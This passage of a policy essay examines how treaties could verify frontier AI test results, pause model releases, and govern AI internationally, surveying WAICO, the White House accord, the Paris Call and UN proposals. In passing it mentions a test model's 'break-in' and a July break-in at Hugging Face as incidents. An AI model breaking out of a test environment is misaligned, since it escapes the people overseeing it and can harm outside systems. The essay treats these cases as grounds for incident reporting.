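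Trade panels can deal with that. In the subsidy cases over Airbus and Boeing, they used special procedures to restrict access to the most sensitive company data. In a 1999 case about Canadian aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body confirmed that a panel may draw unfavourable conclusions if a government refuses to hand over information. Panels can also consult scientists, as they did about hormones in beef. The remedy would be the weak point, since the weights would have spread long before a ruling required the home state to correct its certificate.

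Under an EEA-type arrangement, a permanent authority could take up the case without waiting for a government to sue. The EFTA Surveillance Authority is slow when it pursues a state. The Icelandic pension case, for example, took seven years from complaint to judgment. It has much stronger powers over companies that break competition law, and can search their offices, demand documents, fine them and order interim measures. The European Commission has the same powers, and in 2019 it issued an interim order against the chipmaker Broadcom a little under four months after opening the case. In a similar authority for AI, a small staff bound to secrecy would handle the case file, which is safer than showing it to forty governments. But the authority would need many more technical specialists than a general regulator employs, and the United States and China would have to accept its orders to their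 own companies.

The executive council in the MIRI drafts would be fastest. The home state would have to explain itself within five days, and inspectors could enter within 24 hours of the council's order. They could rerun the test on the developer's machines in time to stop the release. The council could then restrict the developer's work or call for sanctions. The consensus version, though, would let the United States or China block the inspection with one vote. Under the majority version, a group of rivals could order an inspection to slow down a successful competitor or learn its methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the second risk by letting a host cover equipment and negotiate what inspectors see. Such limits would be harder to apply here because the test needs access to the model itself.

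| Type of body | Likely time | Access to secrets | Expertise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO-type council | Two to three years | Poor, since many governments would see the file | Diplomats, who may commission an inquiry | Finding that an appeal may suspend |
| WTO-type panel | Half a year at best, often two years | Restricted evidence; refusal can count against a party | Trade specialists with outside scientists | Correct the measure or face retaliation |
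| EEA-type authority and court | About four months for an interim order, years for a judgment | Good, through a small staff with powers of search | Permanent officials | Binding orders, and fines on companies |
| Executive council with inspectors | One to two weeks if nobody can veto | Very good, on the developer's own machines | Technical inspectors | Restrictions or sanctions |

Only the last could act within the thirty days, but it would also let politicians decide whether a test score counts as a violation. It would be better to divide the work, with inspectors collecting the evidence quickly, technical experts deciding what it shows, and a court or panel settling any legal argument afterwards.

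### Writing the doubt into the annex

Better drafting could have prevented much of this dispute. The annex could have fixed the number of attempts, the computing available for each task, the treatment of cheating, and what happens when a result's margin of error includes the threshold. If the annex had counted a model as crossing the threshold whenever the upper end of its margin reached 50, the home institute's own score of 44 would have been enough, since its margin extended to about 54. The developer would then have had to prove its safeguards, with no need for a tribunal.

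That rule would catch every model that scored above about 40, including some whose true score was below the threshold. Drafters who find this too strict can use more tasks. With 300, the margin falls to just under six points, and with about 1,070 it falls to three. But realistic hacking tasks are expensive to build, and developers may train on any that leak, so the parties would need a reserve of tasks that they rarely used. A fairly cautious rule with a few hundred tasks seems more practical than a precise one with thousands.

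### Stopping a release while experts decide

The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures before it decides a case if the rights at stake are plausible, the matter is urgent and the harm could be irreparable. It held in 2001 that these orders are binding. After Ukraine asked for one against Russia in February 2022, the Court took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order, which shows that the procedure has limited power over a government that has already decided to fight. A government told to make an AI developer wait a month would have much less to lose by complying.

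Publishing model weights fits these conditions well, because it is irreversible and a developer can usually postpone it. Interrupting a release through a company's own servers is less urgent, since the company can withdraw access later. The treaty could therefore provide for an automatic pause before a developer publishes weights, and require a tribunal's order to interrupt other releases.

A standing panel of experts would make a short pause possible. The parties would not have to argue about whom to appoint after a dispute begins, because the pool would already exist, as it does for arbitrators in the WTO's interim appeal arrangement. The EU's AI Act has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts who can warn the Commission about particular models. An AI treaty might keep a pool of about forty, with security clearances arranged in advance, and draw five by lot for each case, excluding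 nationals of the two states in dispute. They would work in a secure room in the home state, with their own testing tools and a fresh set of tasks, and would report within ten days. Their finding on the test score would be final, and the tribunal would decide only what the treaty required as a result.

Security clearances may be the hardest part. The United States and China would each be reluctant to clear the other's specialists, and the two countries employ a large share of the people who understand frontier models. Experts from Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea could fill many of the places, though China might consider most of them too close to the United States. Letting each side strike a few names from the pool before the draw would help, provided enough names remained to form a panel.

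A government might also request pauses to hold up a competitor. Limiting each state to two requests a year, and taking one away if the experts found its complaint baseless, would discourage this without punishing an honest mistake. A pause could last thirty days, and the tribunal could extend it once if the developer had withheld access or the results were still unclear.

If the home state refused to admit the experts, they should report that they could not verify its result, and the treaty should treat the model as above the threshold. Other parties could then keep the model out of their markets. Exclusion would do little to deter a developer about to release the model's weights for free, so the duty to pause publication has to begin when the complaint is filed, before the state can refuse an inspection.

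## What governments founded and proposed in 2026

Rapid tests and expert panels need an organisation to run them. Governments agreed to found one AI organisation in 2026, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but its listed functions do not include inspecting developers or testing models. The year's other initiatives were voluntary promises and calls for talks, made by governments that disagree about whether international AI rules should exist.

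### The Shanghai agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and that no country had formally announced it would join before then. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. The agreement had 38 signatories by November.

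SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 participating countries: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, Singapore or any EU member. A Chinese research centre estimates that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population, but China is the only one with frontier developers.

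WAICO is easy to join. Under Article 10, any state may apply, and the Council, made up of the members, approves applications. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement sets no criteria for admission. An applicant doesn't have to show that it has an AI law, a regulator or a testing institute, so WAICO's terms of entry are closer to ICAO's than to the WTO's. A member can leave on a year's notice.

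The Council is the decision-making body and a Secretariat carries out its decisions. The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that at least two thirds of all members attend. A minority of the membership can therefore be enough, since

2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%.

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote |
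|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras's figures of 13 votes in an organisation of 29 and one vote in an organisation of three both fall short of two thirds. The worry behind them is still reasonable, because WAICO needs only three ratifications to begin work. Despite its global name, it could for a while be an arrangement between two or three governments.

China has no formal veto under these rules, which is unusual for a body that one large country designed. Its influence would come from hosting the headquarters, having by far the most AI expertise of any member, and having technology that many of the others will want. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes, so a developer could help fund the body that coordinates the standards for its products.

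China was the first to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November. Russia's government accepted it about a week later and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The news site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. The agreement requires three ratifications, and China and Russia account for only two, so it may not be in force yet.

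### Standards without inspectors

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, building skills, encouraging open-source development, and aligning "governance rules and technical standards". These are coordinating functions, and none resembles ICAO's power to adopt standards that apply unless most members object, or its duty to report departures from them.

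Magliveras thinks WAICO might nevertheless produce binding principles without a further treaty. That seems doubtful, because an organisation normally needs its members' consent to impose duties on them, and WAICO's function of aligning rules is weak evidence that they have given it. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a laboratory to test frontier models, but it would need some other authority to make a developer hand over a model.

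In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University argues for a WAICO that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and settle disputes. Huang would begin with a framework convention and add protocols, including one for a facility to evaluate frontier models and another for a shared pool of computing power. Developers, affected communities and governments would have an equal voice on an advisory council. The agreement that 38 governments signed falls far short of such a safety regime, perhaps because many fewer would have joined a body with those powers.

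WAICO's standards could matter even if they are not binding, because many members have little capacity to write their own. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. A shared Chinese test would be better than nothing for a country that has no test. But it would be a problem if the same model needed one set of tests for Indonesia and another for the EU, and neither accepted the other's results.

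WAICO's standards might not count as international under trade law either, because they may fail the openness test from the WTO's tuna case. Membership is open to states, a condition that could exclude Taiwan, a WTO member. The Council's power to approve applicants could also be an obstacle, unless approval is a formality. If the standards fail the test, a WAICO member that used them to keep out a foreign model would have to defend its rule without the presumption that an international standard gives.

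Magliveras's review of the agreement's main articles mentions no procedure for settling disputes, though the agreement may still contain one. WAICO's members mainly promise to cooperate, which leaves little for a court to decide, so a dispute clause would become important only if WAICO took on firmer duties.

### China's case for the UN

According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. China argues that the few rich countries that control the technology should not also write the rules. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that Xi also attacked American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. China's argument therefore has a practical side, because a government that cannot buy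 the best chips stands to gain from a principle of equal access.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. At a forum in October 2026, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a broadly agreed framework, as early as possible, to keep AI under human control. The Singaporean newspaper Zaobao reports that the foreign ministry also called for respect for each country's "digital sovereignty" and its right to develop AI in its own way.

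Those two aims conflict once a treaty moves from principles to testing. A rule that keeps frontier models under human control would require inspections of Chinese laboratories, which China could refuse on grounds of sovereignty. But China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and admits its inspectors, so its government can reconcile sovereignty with foreign inspections when it accepts their purpose and its rivals face the same ones.

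Guterres, who attended the signing, said in Shanghai that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, but WAICO is independent of the UN and has no authority over the UN's own AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make binding rules. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Global Dialogue first met that July.

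### The American alternative

The Trump administration objects to the general approach of these plans as well as their details. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance. Kratsios took a similar position at the Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected centralised control.

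The complaint about standards has some merit, as WAICO illustrates, but American absence makes it easier for others to write the rules. The stronger American argument is that most treaties take years, while a government can reach an understanding with a handful of companies in weeks, and nearly all the companies that matter outside China are American.

The administration's domestic substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum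 standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the standards the auditors will apply. This can be fixed, and going from signature to outside auditors in three months is much faster than any treaty in this field. The larger weakness is that a company can stop complying without breaking a law. Foreign governments also have no right to see the findings, although hospitals and banks in their countries use the same models.

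Still, the accord probably reaches more frontier development than WAICO does, because it covers the leading American developers, while WAICO's members host only the Chinese ones. It could also provide terms for a treaty. If the minimum standards turn out to be specific, the United States could promise other governments to keep them in force and share the auditors' main results. A later president could then abandon the standards only by breaking or leaving the treaty.

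Abroad, the administration has accepted one narrow arrangement, the channel with China for reporting AI incidents. It presumably appeals to the administration partly because it requires no new organisation and gives no third country a say. The channel's usefulness is limited because it has no definition of an incident. An American official could in good faith treat a break-in by a test model as a company's security problem, while a Chinese official treated it as an attack.

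### Calls for something broader

Three other appeals for common rules came that autumn. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued on 21 September, asked states to explore a new international institution. Singapore proposed its UN framework convention the same month. On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

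Exploring an institution commits a government to very little, and a framework convention can commit it to little more, as the climate and tobacco treaties illustrate. But Singapore's approach has one advantage over WAICO, because governments that would never join an organisation based in Shanghai could negotiate at the UN without seeming to endorse Chinese leadership. Singapore is also on reasonable terms with both Washington and Beijing.

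Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Council of Europe's convention also calls for testing "where appropriate", and both texts let whoever would have to do the testing decide whether it is appropriate.

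The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors under the White House accord six weeks earlier, so a general dislike of scrutiny doesn't easily explain why they didn't sign. OpenAI and Anthropic joined both agreements. They could end up with separate outside checks under each, and neither set is defined in enough detail to tell whether a single test would satisfy both.

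### Can the UN do it in a year?

Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027. Governments have occasionally worked that fast:

| Treaty | Time to an agreed text | From text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification, 1986 | 5 months after the Chernobyl disaster | 1 month |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Under 7 months | 42 months |
| Climate framework convention, 1992 | 17 months | 22 months |
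| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 40 months | 21 months |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | 60 months | Needs 40 ratifications |

The time for the last four is counted from when the General Assembly authorised the negotiations. The Assembly has given no such mandate for AI, so Guterres's year must also include the debate over whether to negotiate.

The two quick treaties were finished fast for different reasons. Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban could move fast because no nuclear-armed state joined the negotiations, and the treaty binds none of them. A frontier AI treaty could be finished by 2027 in the same way, without the United States and China.

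The accident convention is much more encouraging. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents that might spread radiation across borders, and to supply details such as the time, place and likely release. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed and later ratified it. The duty was easy to meet, and everyone had just seen why it was needed. However, the convention made reporting voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and all three countries opted out of its binding dispute-settlement procedures.

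A treaty on AI incidents could follow that pattern closely, with optional adjudication and a narrow list of events that states must report. The list would be harder to write, because instruments can measure radiation at a border but nothing comparable detects a misbehaving model. The July break-in at Hugging Face would be a good test case, and drafters should revise any definition of a reportable event that doesn't clearly cover it.

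### When one objection is enough

Whether a UN negotiation succeeds may depend on the decision-making rule that governments choose at the first meeting. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. These talks fall under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus.

The talks in November 2026 took place under the same rule. Any one member could block a treaty, or a mandate to negotiate one, however many others were in favour. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Either Russia or Belarus could stop the Geneva talks on its own. In March 2022 Russia held up a session by objecting to its agenda.

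Requiring consensus has a legitimate purpose. A weapons treaty does little if the states that own the weapons are outvoted and stay out, and a government is more willing to negotiate if it knows it cannot be bound without its consent. The rule works badly when a state joins the talks to prevent a result, because that state faces no penalty for refusing and can present its refusal as a request for more discussion.

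Governments have escaped such deadlocks by moving a text to another forum. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which also needs consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later the treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and any one of them can hold it up. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and India has not signed.

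In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at the final negotiating conference, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote a week later. It needed only fifty ratifications, from any states, and was in force by the end of 2014. Russia never signed it, and the United States signed but never ratified. A vote could also produce an AI treaty, which the autonomous weapons talks have not done for their subject, but Russia and the United States would probably stay outside it too.

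For a UN framework convention, a sensible rule would be to seek consensus and allow a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, as the negotiators of the cybercrime convention did. If all 193 members voted, 65 could block a text. WAICO's 38 signatories would supply more than half of those 65 votes if they voted together, although Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya have no obvious reason to follow China on every clause. The United States might leave the negotiations, as it left UN talks on a tax convention in February 2025 while the other governments continued.

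### Four forms an agreement could take

The proposals of 2026 point to four possible arrangements:

| Form | Whose consent it needs | Frontier developers it would reach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN treaty for all states | Most states, or every state under consensus | All, if the United States and China ratify | Years of talks and weak duties |
| Coalition open to later members | The founders only | Few at first, except through market rules | The two leading powers stay out |
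| Rival organisations | Each bloc separately | Both sides', under different rules | Incompatible tests and no shared alarm |
| US-China arrangement | Two governments | Most of them | No voice for anyone else |

A coalition of willing states is the easiest kind of agreement to start, and the usual precedent is the campaign against landmines. After consensus talks failed to ban the weapon in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, but the ban still changed what many armies bought and used. In 2025, however, five members that border Russia, which had kept its mines, gave notice that they would leave because they felt threatened by it.

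That suggests a coalition that limits AI training would struggle, and one that only shares incident reports would struggle much less. The signatories of the Paris Call could turn their promise of alerts into a treaty duty without waiting for anyone else, and the United States or China could adopt the common format later. A coalition that caps training would depend on the kind of pressure that the middle-power drafts describe, and it is unlikely to have enough.

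If governments do nothing further, they will get rival organisations, but these would not necessarily become closed blocs. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's AI convention and the WAICO agreement, and Article 3 of the latter includes cooperation with other international organisations. The Council can also admit non-member states as observers. A government that belongs to two groups can pass test methods and warnings between them. The arrangement fails where it is most needed, because Georgia's signing both agreements does not give American inspectors access to Chinese data centres or Chinese inspectors access to American ones.

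Only the US-China arrangement begins with the governments that can stop most frontier training, and it needs the least formal text. The two could agree on what counts as an incident and take the small first steps that Scher and colleagues suggest, such as giving notice of large training runs, even while disagreeing completely about the UN. But they could not easily prove to other countries that they were keeping their promises, or that they had not divided the market between them.

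The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how an agreement among a few states can gain wide membership. After years of failed talks on a broader ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks. They signed it on 5 August and opened it to all states three days later, and it entered into force in October. More than a hundred states joined, but France and China refused and continued testing in the atmosphere. The three founders kept a veto over amendments, which other governments accepted because the treaty stopped most of the fallout.

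The comparison makes an AI agreement look easier to verify than it would be. Each founder could detect the others' atmospheric tests from a distance, and they left out underground tests partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. A US-China agreement would likewise have to begin with what each side can check. That could reasonably include very large data centres and incidents that harm outsiders, but not the training methods used inside a laboratory.

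Of the four, a short US-China agreement on notice and incidents that other states may join looks the most attainable, provided its text gives later members the warnings as well as the duties. Singapore's convention could proceed alongside it and address the broader questions of access, aid and representation, which would take longer to settle. Both would be harder to arrange if either government treated incident reports as concessions to the other. The US elections and China's progress in chips could make this more or less likely within a year or two.
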